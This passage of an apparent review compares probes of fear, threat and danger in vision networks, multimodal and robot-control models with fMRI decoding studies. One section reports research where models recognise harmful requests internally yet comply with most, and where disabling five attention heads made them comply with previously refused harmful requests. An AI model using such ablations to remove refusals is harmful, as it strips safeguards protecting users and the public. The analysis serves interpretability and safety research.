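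The inference from "could support" to "does support" is weak. If a network separates gravestones from other objects, a probe can predict that people will find a photograph of a gravestone sad. The probe would do just as well even if people felt sad only because they know what a gravestone is for. As long as most objects have a typical feeling attached to them, good recognition is enough to predict the average rating, wherever the feeling comes from.

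Testing more networks can't settle this question, because a network's activations for a picture are the same no matter who rates it. Evidence has to come from cases where the picture stays the same and the feeling changes, as in the brain comparison. Its result favours the view that visual areas carry predictive features and that felt fear depends on further processing. But the Bayes factors in the relevant regions were 2 or 3, so a modest effect of fear on visual areas remains possible.

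Some of Conwell and colleagues' own results also fit prediction from learned features better than one general signal for how good or bad a scene is. Predictions from probes trained on the beauty of landscapes in one image set correlated at about 0.45 with ratings of landscapes in the other. For a probe trained on the beauty of faces and tested on the whole first set, the correlation was only 0.06. None of these studies included the matching test for threat, such as training a probe on feared animals and applying it to weapons or traffic. The networks in the spider study predicted differences in fear within one kind of animal, which recognizing the animal alone would not explain. But the study does not show that the same features would raise the predicted fear of anything else.

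## Danger and fear read from multimodal models

Image-recognition networks do not output judgments of danger, so researchers could compare the probes in the previous section only with human ratings. Because multimodal models answer questions, refuse requests and sometimes move a robot's arm, researchers can compare what probes read from a model's activations with what the model does. Several recent studies do this, but they use "safety" and "fear" to mean quite different things.

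### Four targets

A paper on safety or fear in a multimodal model may be about danger shown in the image, an emotion that the image shows or evokes, a harmful request from the user, or the model's own coming refusal. Each of these can occur without the others:

| Input | Danger shown | Fear shown | Harmful request | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pan on fire, with "How do I put this out?" | Yes | No | No | No |
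| A frightened face, with "What is she feeling?" | No | Yes | No | No |
| A white image with a typed request for bomb instructions | No | No | Yes | Often not |
| A bread knife, with "How do I sharpen this?", given to an overcautious model | No | No | No | Yes |

A probe for frightened faces may miss a burning pan, and a probe for harmful requests may miss both the face and the pan. These targets are easy to confuse because they often occur together. For example, a request for help with a weapon may come with a picture of one, and a model that recognises the request as harmful may refuse it. A probe's readout can also track the model's answer more closely than the situation, as it did in the SSU-Bench study of safety verdicts.

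### Harmful requests that models separate but still answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, studied harmful requests in three 7-billion-parameter models: MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. The harmful inputs came from three test collections, including one with the request printed inside the image, and the harmless inputs came from three ordinary sets of questions about pictures. MiniGPT-v2 complied with 93% to 99% of the harmful inputs in each collection.

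Wang and colleagues plotted the last token's activations with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep neighbours together. In MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs overlapped in the early layers, formed separate clusters around layer 15 and overlapped again near the output. The researchers conclude that the model is aware of the risk internally but does not consistently express it in words.

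The map is weak evidence that the distinction fades in the later layers, because t-SNE can hide a difference that a linear probe would find. The paper's results suggest that this happened, since a probe could still read the distinction from MiniGPT-v2's output even though the model complied with harmful inputs. The probe, a logistic regression on the output scores (one number for each possible next token), correctly classified 87%, 99% and 100% of the harmful inputs from the three collections, and 70%, 100% and 99% of the harmless ones.

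These probes might have recognised which dataset an input came from, not whether it was harmful. Wang and colleagues so also tested harmful and harmless inputs with a similar format, using ten training examples. On one such set, the plain probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in all three models, which is much better evidence that they detect harmfulness. On the other, the probe for LLaVA had an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of 0.50, so the accuracy probably reflects unequal class sizes.

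Refusal seems to depend on a different part of the network. Disabling five attention heads, chosen for their effect on harmful inputs, made LLaVA comply with 59% of the requests it had previously refused, and MiniGPT-v2 with 67%. The most important heads were mostly in early layers, before those where the two kinds of input separated clearly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models check for safety before fully processing the input's meaning.

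Their remedy replaces a token's state in an earlier layer with its projection onto the same token's state in a later one:

h′(early) = [h(early)·h(late) / h(late)·h(late)] × h(late)

The new state has the same direction as the later state, and the fraction sets its length. A logistic regression on the output scores then blocks the request if the estimated probability of harm is above one half. For MiniGPT-v2, compliance on the largest collection fell from 98.9% to 1.3%. But the added classifier blocks the requests, so this result does not show that the model itself has begun to act on the information. The experiments also do not test for depicted danger, since a photograph of a fire with an innocent question would count as harmless.

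### Fear in stories, faces and scenes

An emotion label is closer to threat, but its meaning depends on the examples used to define it. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses seven sets of examples of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Three sets contain stories written by language models, two contain photographs of faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), one contains generated portraits and one contains generated scenes. For each fearful scene, the researchers asked an image generator for a photograph of a given topic with an atmosphere of fear. They kept every result, so a fearful scene may not show anything that could harm someone.

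They ran these examples through Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. For each model and set, they extracted one vector per emotion at about two-thirds of the model's depth:

1. Average the activations over all image tokens, or over a story's tokens from the 50th onward.
2. Average the results for each emotion, then subtract the mean of the six emotion averages.
3. Remove the main directions in which neutral examples vary, enough to cover half of their variance, and scale the vector to length 1.

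The fear vector therefore points from the average emotional example towards the average fearful one. It resembles the difference between class means described earlier, except that the other emotions take the place of a safe class.

The researchers compared vectors using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Within a model, text and image vectors for the same emotion had an average cosine between 0.15 and 0.31, depending on the model and sets. That is low but higher than chance would produce, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

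The relations among the emotions agreed better between text and images. The researchers found a rotation that matched the text vectors to the image vectors for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. With AffectNet and the generated images, the cosine for the sixth emotion averaged between 0.29 and 0.53, and it clearly beat the same procedure with shuffled emotion labels in all 27 comparisons. With RAF-DB, it averaged only 0.08 to 0.21 and clearly beat the shuffled-label procedure in four of nine comparisons. Because the sixth emotion had still contributed to the mean subtracted in step 2, this tests whether the pattern of six emotions carries over, not whether a model could place an entirely new emotion.

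This pattern depended more on the choice of examples than on the choice of model. Xing and colleagues measured the distances between the six vectors and correlated these distances across conditions. The median correlation was 0.95 for the same examples in different models, but 0.66 for different examples in the same model. Fear was closer to anger in RAF-DB, but closer to surprise in AffectNet and most other sets. The main axis of variation matched human ratings of valence fairly consistently, but how well the next axis matched arousal varied a lot between sets. A fear direction from one collection of faces therefore represents fear in general poorly, and threat even more poorly.

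#### From emotion to "dangerous"

To test whether these vectors affect answers, the researchers added them to every image token while a model judged how the person in a photograph felt. In Qwen3-VL, on faces from AffectNet, image vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average. Vectors from stories raised it by 4.77, though their cosine similarity to the image vectors was only 0.25. Random directions of the same length had little effect. Steering changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of RAF-DB faces, but its answer about gender for only 2%.

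Removing all differences along the six image vectors lowered emotion recognition accuracy on AffectNet from 0.986 to 0.781, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.990. The model therefore relies partly on these directions but also uses other information about emotion. On RAF-DB, steering raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 2.63 when the question concerned the person in the picture, 1.78 when it concerned the assistant, and 1.91 when it concerned someone absent from the image. Some of the effect therefore looks like a general tendency to name the emotion, whoever the question is about.

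In the experiment closest to threat, Qwen3-VL judged whether the picture was safe or dangerous. Adding fear shifted its log-odds towards "dangerous" by 1.98 on RAF-DB and 1.13 on AffectNet, and happiness shifted them towards "safe". Anger had a larger effect than fear, at 2.60 and 1.42. An angry person may be dangerous to others, whereas a frightened person is more likely to be in danger, and the question did not distinguish the two. The faces had no danger labels, so the result links emotion to the word "dangerous" but does not show any improvement in recognising danger.

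#### Transfer to a fourth architecture

Directions from one model usually don't work in another, because each network arranges its activations differently. The emotion vectors of Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines near zero. Xing and colleagues ran the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs through both models and found the rotation that best matched their activations. They then applied it to the emotion vectors, which they had not used to fit the rotation. The average cosine rose to 0.47, or 0.70 when they fitted the rotation on neutral faces instead. With the ImageNet rotation, Ministral-3's vectors also steered Qwen3-VL, raising the matching emotion's log-probability by 3.33, compared with 0.04 without the rotation.

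The researchers then averaged the aligned vectors over all three models and seven sets and transferred the averages to the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of a fourth architecture, Gemma-3. The averages resembled Gemma's own emotion vectors and steered its answers in both versions. The averages included none of Gemma's emotion vectors, but the researchers did need its activations for shared pictures to fit the translation. This is good evidence that different models organise emotions in partly similar ways. But the three original models are less varied than they seem, because InternVL3.5 builds on a Qwen3 language model and its image vectors already had a cosine of 0.71 with those of Qwen3-VL.

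### A fear direction in building inspections

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested a fear direction on inspecting buildings after earthquakes, a task that has correct answers to score against, unlike the safe-or-dangerous question. The idea came from research suggesting that fear makes people more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised too few alarms on this task, although it had raised too many in the excavator study.

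#### What the probe decoded

Zhou first looked for emotion in Qwen's responses to FindingEmo, a collection of photographs that annotators labelled for the overall emotion of each scene. The classes were happiness, sadness, neutral and "fear/threat", which combined scenes labelled apprehension, fear or terror. The fear/threat class therefore records an emotion, not whether anyone was in danger. To avoid finding a direction that represented rubble instead of emotion, Zhou removed pictures that resembled building damage, disasters or war. The filter excluded 45% of the fear/threat pictures, probably including many scenes of real danger, but only 7% of the happy ones.

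The probe was a logistic regression on the last token of a prompt that asked the model to choose one of the four emotions. Zhou trained it on 844 pictures, chose its penalty on another 280 and tested it on a further 280, with equal numbers from each class. Balanced accuracy rose from chance (0.250) at layer 0 to 0.714 at layer 22 of 28. At that layer, the probe was least accurate on fear/threat scenes, recognising 62.9% of them, compared with 80.0% of the happy scenes, 72.9% of the sad ones and 70.0% of the neutral ones.

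Separate regressions on the annotators' ratings explained 72.9% of the variance in valence at layer 22 but at most 29.7% of the variance in arousal, at layer 26. The fear/threat pictures had slightly lower arousal ratings than the sad ones (3.41 against 3.75 on a scale from 0 to 6), although Zhou had expected them to have higher ratings. Higher arousal therefore cannot explain how the probe distinguished fear from sadness.

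The model's own answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.657, not far below the probe's. Since the prompt asked for the emotion, the probe may have read the answer the model was about to give. Zhou avoided the most obvious form of this problem by not recording at the first answer token, where a probe reached 0.661 at layer 0 because the token itself revealed the answer. But activations at the last prompt token can also encode the upcoming answer by layer 22, so a neutral prompt would have been a stronger test.

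#### What steering changed

To steer the model, Zhou took the average difference between its states for fear/threat and neutral scenes at layers 22 to 24, and added half of that difference to the model's states. The added amount was about 7% of a typical state's length, compared with 50% in Xing and colleagues' main tests. Steering raised the share of "fear" among emotion answers by 7.5 percentage points on the validation pictures but by 45.7 points on the test pictures, and Zhou does not explain why the effects differ so much.

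The building test used photographs of 65 buildings. Inspectors had labelled 37 of them unsafe ("Red") and 28 safe or restricted. In the first stage, Qwen wrote a structured description of the damage. In the second, it received this description, similar past cases and inspection rules, and chose a rating. The table shows the results as numbers of buildings, with sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). A lower c means a greater tendency to answer Red. The counts in the last row are those that reproduce the published d′ and c.

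| Condition | Unsafe buildings called Red, of 37 | Other buildings called Red, of 28 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, lower cut-off for Red | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding the fear direction made the model find 18 more unsafe buildings and raise ten false alarms. Subtracting it eliminated all Red ratings. Adding a happiness direction of the same relative strength changed the number of unsafe buildings detected by only one. The large change in c is strong evidence that the fear direction made Red ratings more common, although Zhou tested only one random direction at this strength. Every sadness direction made the model unusable, so sadness could not be compared with fear, and the effect may come from negative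 emotion in general.

Zhou concludes that steering moved the criterion without improving discrimination. The computed d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03 after steering, but this is not enough to establish a decline in discrimination. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so Zhou added half a case to each count and one to each total before computing it. With the same correction, a single false alarm in the unsteered run would have lowered its d′ to 1.03 as well.

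The comparison with a lower cut-off seems to favour steering, but by too little to show that steering beats a simple change of threshold. When both methods gave 38 Red ratings, d′ was 1.03 with steering and 0.53 with the lower cut-off, a gap that comes from three more correct detections and three fewer false alarms. Zhou presents this comparison as the practical case for steering. Comparing the AUROC of the model's Red score before and after steering, on a much larger set of buildings, would be a better test.

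#### More than a moved threshold

Zhou also steered each stage separately. Steering only the written description produced 94% of the increase in detected unsafe buildings. Steering only the final rating, with the description, past cases and rules held fixed, produced the remaining 6%, or one building. Most of the increase therefore came from giving the rating stage different evidence, which is hard to reconcile with Zhou's statement that the model became readier to act on evidence it already had. The change in c describes the whole system's answers and does not show that a threshold moved inside the model.

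The descriptions' average damage score rose both when Zhou added the fear direction (from 5.02 to 6.57) and when Zhou subtracted it (from 5.31 to 6.60), although the ratings rose in one case and fell in the other. With fear added, the description gave the same construction type as before for only 27 of the 65 buildings, so the direction evidently affected more than the assessment of danger.

Zhou identified 256 units that matter for recognising fear, but they did not help to explain the result. Silencing them reduced the share of fear/threat pictures the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points, or nine of 70 pictures, and hardly affected the other emotions. Silencing random sets of units had almost no effect. In the building task, though, silencing or amplifying the same 256 units changed the number of detected unsafe buildings by only one, so units can matter for recognising fear without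 mattering for judging danger.

### Robot-control models and visible harm

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) asked whether such models react internally when harm becomes visible and whether they then move away from it. They used 1,200 computer-generated videos from RoboShackles and 306 from HomeSafe-Bench in which a robot causes harm, for example by starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. They tested three models, VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA, each in two versions trained for different simulated tasks, and gave the instruction "complete the household task" with every frame.

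The target was visible harm rather than threat, because the "calm" comparison frames came from earlier in the videos and could already show a hazard, such as a knife near someone's hand.

#### Unusual change without a probe

Vo and Phung did not train a supervised probe. They measured how unusual each change in the activations was compared with the changes between calm frames. If h and h(previous) are the activations for two successive sampled frames, the rate of change is

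δ = (h − h(previous)) / time between the frames

and the score, which they call transition surprise, is

Q = √[Σ (δⱼ − meanⱼ)² / varianceⱼ]

The mean and variance of each activation's rate of change come from calm frames in other videos. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each variance so that none is zero.) Suppose a layer has two activations whose changes in calm frames average 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A change of (3, 2) gives Q = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2, and so does a change of (−3, −2). A probe could put them on opposite sides of a boundary, but Q measures only how unusual a change is. A cushion falling off a sofa might therefore score as high as a knife falling on a foot.

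In all six model versions and both collections, Q rose in the vision and language parts as harm approached and peaked when the harm became visible. The parts that generate movements responded less. However, calm frames come from the start of a video, and generated videos tend to drift away from their first frame, which could also raise Q. When Vo and Phung compared frames only with calm frames from the same second of a video, the rise before impact disappeared in HomeSafe-Bench, but the peak at impact remained. In RoboShackles, this control hardly changed the result.

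Motion in the picture followed the same course, so matching frames by time alone could not separate a response to harm from a response to movement. Vo and Phung therefore also matched frames by how much the objects moved and how much the picture changed in other ways, such as flames or spills. This reduced the difference in the vision and language parts near the moment of harm to about a third of its original size. HomeSafe-Bench had too few suitable calm frames to match on both time and visual change, so the combined control applies only to RoboShackles.

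The remaining third could be a response to harm, but the matching was coarse. It sorted motion and other visual change into at most seven levels each, so frames at the same level can still differ. The strongest remaining sign of a response to harm came from GR00T N1.7. Its language layers stayed unusually active in this sense after harm began, even when the researchers matched frames by time, visual change and type of danger. A supervised probe could test this further if the training set included harmless events with similar motion, such as a cushion falling where a knife fell in another video.

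#### Which way the arm moved

To study movement, the researchers reconstructed the positions of the robot's gripper and the danger in a simulator, using estimates of depth from the image. They then compared the distance between them before and after the model's first action:

R = reduction in distance to the danger / distance moved by the gripper

If the gripper moves 4 cm and ends up 3 cm closer to the danger, R is 0.75. Vo and Phung counted values above 0.5 as movement straight at the danger and values below −0.5 as movement away. They kept only frames whose positions they could reconstruct without adjustment, which left 815 frames from RoboShackles and 166 from HomeSafe-Bench. This filter excluded most RoboShackles scenes in the category for harm to people.

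On RoboShackles, all three models' first actions mostly moved towards the danger. The same was true of GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA on HomeSafe-Bench, but X-VLA's first actions there moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often. Vo and Phung suggest that models may still carry out the task by default even when they register danger internally.

The movements fit that suggestion but do not show that the models detected danger but failed to act on it. Harm in these videos often happens where the robot is working, so a model that reaches for the nearest object would also move towards the harm. Approaching may even be the right response in some cases, such as a dropped mug. Vo and Phung acknowledge that they cannot tell whether visible harm changed the movement, because they did not take the same measurement on calm frames.

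## How network activations differ from brain recordings

In a brain study, researchers can pair a coloured light with shocks for some participants and not others, so that the same light is threatening only to some. Participants can also report how afraid they feel. Neither is possible with a probe on a frozen network. But brain recordings are noisy and usually cover few scenes, so the same accuracy can mean different things in a brain and in a network.

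### Threat and safety in 1,465 people

In *Distributed neural representations of conditioned threat in the human brain*, Wen, Pace-Schott and colleagues (2024) trained threat decoders on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans from 425 people and tested them on scans from another 1,040. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

The people in the training set saw three coloured lights. In the conditioning phase, a mild shock followed each of two lights 62.5% of the time and never followed the third. The colours that signalled a shock differed between participants, so no decoder could succeed just by recognising a colour. In the extinction phase, one of the threatening lights and the safe light appeared without shocks. All three lights returned the next day in a recall phase, again without shocks.

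The researchers divided each phase into blocks of eight trials. For each person and block, they computed one activity map for the threatening light and one for the safe light, then trained a regularised logistic regression to tell them apart. They scored this decoder by forced choice, where chance accuracy is 50%. It received both maps from a person outside the training folds, and the map with the higher readout counted as the threat.

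The table compares regions traditionally linked to threat, such as the amygdala, the hippocampus and parts of the insula and prefrontal cortex, with the rest of the brain.

| Block | Traditional threat regions | Rest of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, first | 70.5% | 88.6% |
| Conditioning, last | 68.7% | 77.5% |
| Extinction, first | 62.4% | 80.2% |
| Recall, first (light from the extinction phase) | 68.0% | 74.6% |

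Decoders using the rest of the brain still did better than those using the amygdala when the researchers matched the number of voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. This shows that information about the threat was widespread, not that the amygdala is unimportant. Some of that information may concern the response to the threat, since the useful regions included motor and touch areas, which might be active because people brace for a shock. Results were similar on trials with no shock during or just before them, so the decoders weren't simply detecting shocks, but they could have been detecting the expectation of one.

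In the traditional regions, decoding accuracy fell to between 51% and 54% after the first extinction block, no better than chance. The lights looked the same but no longer predicted shocks. Because Wen and colleagues trained a new decoder for every block, the difference between the maps must have faded. A frozen network would have produced the same activations for the lights throughout.

In a harder test, the researchers trained four new decoders, one per conditioning block, on 24 regions across the brain, then applied them without retraining to seven datasets from other laboratories.

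| Test data | People | What the decoder had to separate | Accuracy of the four decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual human figures | 299 | Cue with shocks, cue without | 78–91% |
| Faces and houses | 94 | Cue with shocks, cue without | 69–91% |
| Animals and tools | 48 | Cue with shocks, cue without | 79–88% |
| Tones | 68 | Cue with shocks, cue without | 51–84% |
| Frightening pictures | 65 | Strong fear, weak fear | 74–82% |
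| Unpleasant pictures | 182 | Strong negative emotion, weak negative emotion | 51–75% |
| Heat on the arm | 59 | Painful, warm | 49–71% |
| Photographs of people they knew | The same 59 | Ex-partner, friend | 51–61% |

A decoder trained on coloured lights also worked on faces, houses, animals and tools, which is strong evidence of transfer between cues. It's much weaker evidence of a general threat signal, because all the conditioning experiments used electric shocks and none of these tests involved a cue for a different harm. The decoders may have learned to detect the expectation of a shock. Wen and colleagues caution that they cannot separate general features of conditioned threat from features of the experiment they trained on.

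### A pattern for felt fear

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, trained a decoder on people's reported fear. In the scanner, 67 people viewed 80 photographs of people, animals and scenes for six seconds each. They imagined being in each situation and then rated their fear from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged each person's brain activity over all the pictures that person gave the same rating, which produced up to five maps per person. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the rating from a map.

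They tested the decoder on 20 more people in a similar experiment and on 31 people from an earlier study by Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues. Those 31 had rated their fear of different kinds of animals before being scanned.

| | Training group, cross-validated | Validation group | Generalisation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67 | 20 | 31 |
| Mean correlation within a person | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
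| Correlation across all people and ratings | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Strong against weak fear, forced choice | 100% | 100% | 87% |

The decoder is better at ranking one person's states than at comparing people. A readout that corresponds to a rating of 3 in one person may correspond to a 4 in another, because people use the scale differently and their brain responses differ in strength. Across the whole training group, the readout explained only 17% of the variance in ratings.

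Averaging also has a large effect. When Zhou and colleagues applied the decoder to the brain's response to each single picture, the mean correlation within a person was 0.38 in the training group, compared with 0.89 for the averaged maps. If a single response has correlation r with the rating, and the errors are independent, then averaging n responses at each rating should give roughly

r(averaged) = √[r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/n)]

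With 80 pictures spread evenly over five ratings, each rating has 16 pictures (n = 16), and averaging over them would raise a correlation of 0.38 to 0.85. Averaging can therefore account for nearly all of the difference. It removes both scanner noise and real variation between pictures that people found equally frightening. Averaging a network's activations over scenes with the same rating would also raise a probe's score, even though the network has no scanner noise.

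The readout was not completely specific to fear. Averaged over people, its value for each picture correlated at 0.77 with ratings of fear, but also at 0.66 with arousal and 0.64 with disgust. It had no significant correlation with simple visual properties such as clutter and edge strength.

### Do conditioned threat and felt fear have separate patterns?

Theorists disagree about whether the brain systems that detect and respond to threats also produce the feeling of fear. Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying a decoder of felt fear to conditioned threat, and a decoder of conditioned threat to felt fear. Their fear decoder distinguished cues that predicted a shock from cues that didn't with 57% accuracy for tones and 62% for visual cues, neither significantly above chance. A decoder that Reddan and colleagues had earlier trained on conditioned tones classified the visual cues with 93%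 accuracy, but its correlations with fear ratings in three groups were 0.16, 0.18 and 0.24, none of them significant. Zhou and colleagues conclude that conditioned threat and felt fear have distinct representations.

The later results complicate this conclusion. Wen and colleagues' decoders, trained on coloured lights, separated strong from weak fear in 74% to 82% of the people who saw the frightening pictures in Zhou and colleagues' own experiment (second table above). This accuracy was not significantly different from the decoders' accuracy on conditioned threat.

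Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Zhou and colleagues correlated the threat decoder's readout with ratings across all people at once, a measure that lowered even their own fear decoder's score from 0.89 to 0.57. Wen and colleagues compared two maps from the same person, which cancels out differences between people. They also had far more training data. Their decoders might also respond to something broader than threat, such as alarm or close attention, which frightening pictures also produce. Three of the four scored between 70% and 75% on generally unpleasant pictures.

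The evidence suggests that the patterns differ but overlap, and does not support the stronger claim that they are independent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the fear and conditioning experiments used different stimuli and procedures, so some of the difference between the patterns may be unrelated to fear or threat. Using the same pictures as shock cues in one session and for fear ratings in another would remove much of this problem.

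### Two kinds of data

| | Brain recordings | Network activations |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same scene gives a different recording each time | The same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| Units | Averages over many cells, or a small sample of cells | Every unit in every layer |
| Timing | Seconds with fMRI, milliseconds with electrical or magnetic recordings | A known order of layers and tokens |
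| Examples | Often under a hundred scenes per person, occasionally thousands | As many scenes as researchers can label |
| Individuals | Dozens to hundreds of people | Often one to three models |
| Interventions | Stimulation, drugs and the study of injuries | Exact changes to any activation |
| Training history | Mostly unknown, but an experiment can add to it | Objective often known, data often unpublished |
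| Self-report | Ratings from the person in the scanner | Answers computed by the network under study |

A network produces identical activations each time it is shown the same picture, so a probe has to be tested on new pictures. Brain recordings vary between showings, so researchers can test a decoder on new recordings of the pictures it was trained on. But Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, warn that success on this test is weak evidence that a brain area represents categories. A decoder trained on particular pictures of cats and dogs should pass it even with recordings from the retina, which does not sort animals into kinds.

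An fMRI voxel averages over many neurons. If half of them respond to threats and the other half to safe scenes, the average can be the same for both kinds of scene. Researchers often smooth the fMRI maps as well, which blurs them further. Researchers who study a network don't have to average its activations, although they often average over tokens for convenience.

The fear readout in Zhou and colleagues' study began to rise about four seconds after a picture appeared, because blood flow responds slowly. Electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the head are much faster. *Visual Representations*, a review by Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023), reports that an object's position becomes decodable after 50 to 70 milliseconds and its basic category, such as dog or boat, after more than 100. Layers in a network also have an order, but matching early layers with early moments is risky because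 brain areas send signals in both directions, while each layer in a standard vision encoder receives input only from earlier ones. A late signal in visual cortex may therefore have come back from elsewhere in the brain.

Brain studies tend to scan many people but use few scenes, while network studies use many scenes but test few models. Wen and colleagues can make claims about new people, but their training set contained only three lights. The excavator study used 710 images and two models, so it supports claims about similar images in those models but hardly any about models in general. Scanning another person adds an independent case, but running the same model again does not.

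Researchers can align different people's brains by anatomy, so a decoder trained on some people can work on others. Units in two separately trained networks don't correspond in this way, so Xing and colleagues had to rotate one model's emotion vectors before they resembled another's. Anatomical alignment is only approximate, though, and loses fine patterns unique to each person.

Researchers can intervene far more precisely on a network than on a human brain, because they can replace a single activation and rerun the model with everything else unchanged. Evidence from human brains often depends on injuries that researchers did not control. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with damage to both amygdalae who never reported more than minimal fear, while other patients with such damage panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide. The amygdala may therefore be needed for some kinds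 of fear and not others, but these patients also differ in many other ways.

Developers can know what objective they trained a network on, and researchers can compare the trained network with an untrained copy. Nobody has a record of everything a person has seen, but in a conditioning experiment researchers decide which cue becomes threatening for each participant, so they know the part of the person's history that matters most for the label. Developers could do something similar by training copies of a network identically except for which objects are paired with harm.

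Brain studies can use self-reports to check what a person felt, but network studies have no comparable check. People can misjudge or misreport their fear, but their ratings are still evidence of how they felt. A vision-language model can also rate how frightening a picture is. Because the model learned from human writing, its rating may reflect how people describe such pictures, so it cannot confirm that a probe has found a felt state.

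### What noise does to accuracy

Suppose that a linear readout has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of values for threats and another of the same width for safe scenes. If d′ is the distance between their means divided by the standard deviation within each class, and both classes are equally common, the best cut-off has an accuracy of

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. At a separation of d′ = 3, accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93%.

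Now suppose that a scanner measures the same readout and adds noise with eight times the within-class variance. The total variance is 1 + 8 = 9 times the original, so the standard deviation triples and d′ falls from 3 to 1. Accuracy drops to Φ(0.5), or 69%, although the underlying difference between threats and safe scenes is unchanged. Averaging k recordings of each scene reduces the noise, and the separation becomes

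d′ = 3 / √(1 + 8/k)

| Recordings averaged per scene | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 4 | 1.73 | 81% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 89% |
| No measurement noise | 3.00 | 93% |

The remaining 7% of errors come from threats and safe scenes that overlap in the readout itself, so averaging more recordings cannot remove them.

An accuracy of 69% in a brain study is therefore ambiguous. The two classes may produce clearly different neural activity that the scanner blurs, or they may overlap in the neural activity itself. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same point about linear separability, which means that a flat boundary could divide the two classes without error. Above-chance accuracy shows that some linearly decodable information is present, but to claim separability, researchers would have to show that the remaining errors come from noise and incomplete sampling of the neurons, which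 is usually hard.

Network activations can be read without the measurement noise of brain recordings. If a well-trained linear probe has plenty of examples, reliable labels and all the relevant activations, an accuracy of 69% means that the classes overlap for a linear readout at that layer. In practice, these conditions often aren't met, so a low score may instead come from a small training set, averaged patches or disputed labels.

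Robinson and colleagues say that about 60% accuracy is a common result for two classes in recordings that follow brain activity over time. They argue that a result should be judged by its reliability, because accuracy also depends on choices such as how many trials researchers average. A reliable 60% in a brain recording can be informative, since the signal was detectable despite a lot of noise. The same score is very easy to reach in a network, because even random layers preserve much of what is in the image.

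Accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Forced choice is easier than labelling one map at a time, because the decoder only has to put two maps in the right order. With independent Gaussian readouts, forced-choice accuracy is Φ(d′/√2). At d′ = 1 this is 76%, compared with 69% for ordinary accuracy, where each map is labelled separately. Comparing two maps from the same person also removes that person's general level of activity, which both maps share. The 88.6% from the conditioning study therefore should not be compared with a probe's ordinary accuracy. The closest match in the excavator study is the 78.6% of pairs in which Qwen's answer score was higher for the near image.

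### Classifier weights are not a map of the signal

One problem common to both kinds of data is that a probe can give a large weight to an activation or voxel that carries no signal. In the earlier example, one activation equalled threat plus brightness and another equalled brightness alone, so the probe used weights of (1, −1) to cancel the brightness. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same effect in voxels that share noise.

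Haufe and colleagues, who analysed this problem in 2014, proposed a correction that turns weights into a pattern. For a readout z = w·h, the pattern value for activation j is

aⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, z) / Var(z)

The top line measures how much the activation rises and falls with the readout. In the brightness example, z is 1 for every threat and 0 for every safe scene, so its variance over the six scenes is 0.25. Its covariance is 0.25 with the first activation and 0 with the second. Dividing these by the variance gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first activation changes with threat. In this example, the pattern equals the difference between the class means, which is the vector that many steering experiments add.

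Wen and colleagues used this correction before interpreting their maps. Parts of the cingulate cortex and the front of the insula were more active for the threatening light throughout, while the hippocampus was more active for the safe one. The amygdala was more active for the threatening light in some blocks and for the safe one in others, though the researchers did not test those changes for significance.

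Because a decoder's weights differ from the brain's response pattern, a low correlation between two decoders' weights does not show that the brain responds differently to fear and threat. Zhou and colleagues report that the weights of their fear decoder and the earlier threat decoder had a correlation of only 0.02 across the brain. But suppose that two regions respond equally to threat and to fear, each rising by 3. In the threat experiment, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first region and 10 in the second, and in the fear experiment these values are swapped. When noise is independent, the best weight for a region is its signal divided by its noise variance, so the weights are (3, 0.03) for threat and (0.03, 3) for fear. These vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02, although the brain's response is the same.

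The threat decoder would also fail on the fear data, with its accuracy dropping from 93% to about 56%, because it relies on a region that is now very noisy. Real experiments are unlikely to differ this much, but the example shows that different noise could produce both results that Zhou and colleagues rely on. Comparing the corrected patterns would be a better test than comparing the weights.

### An experimenter's decoder and the brain's own use

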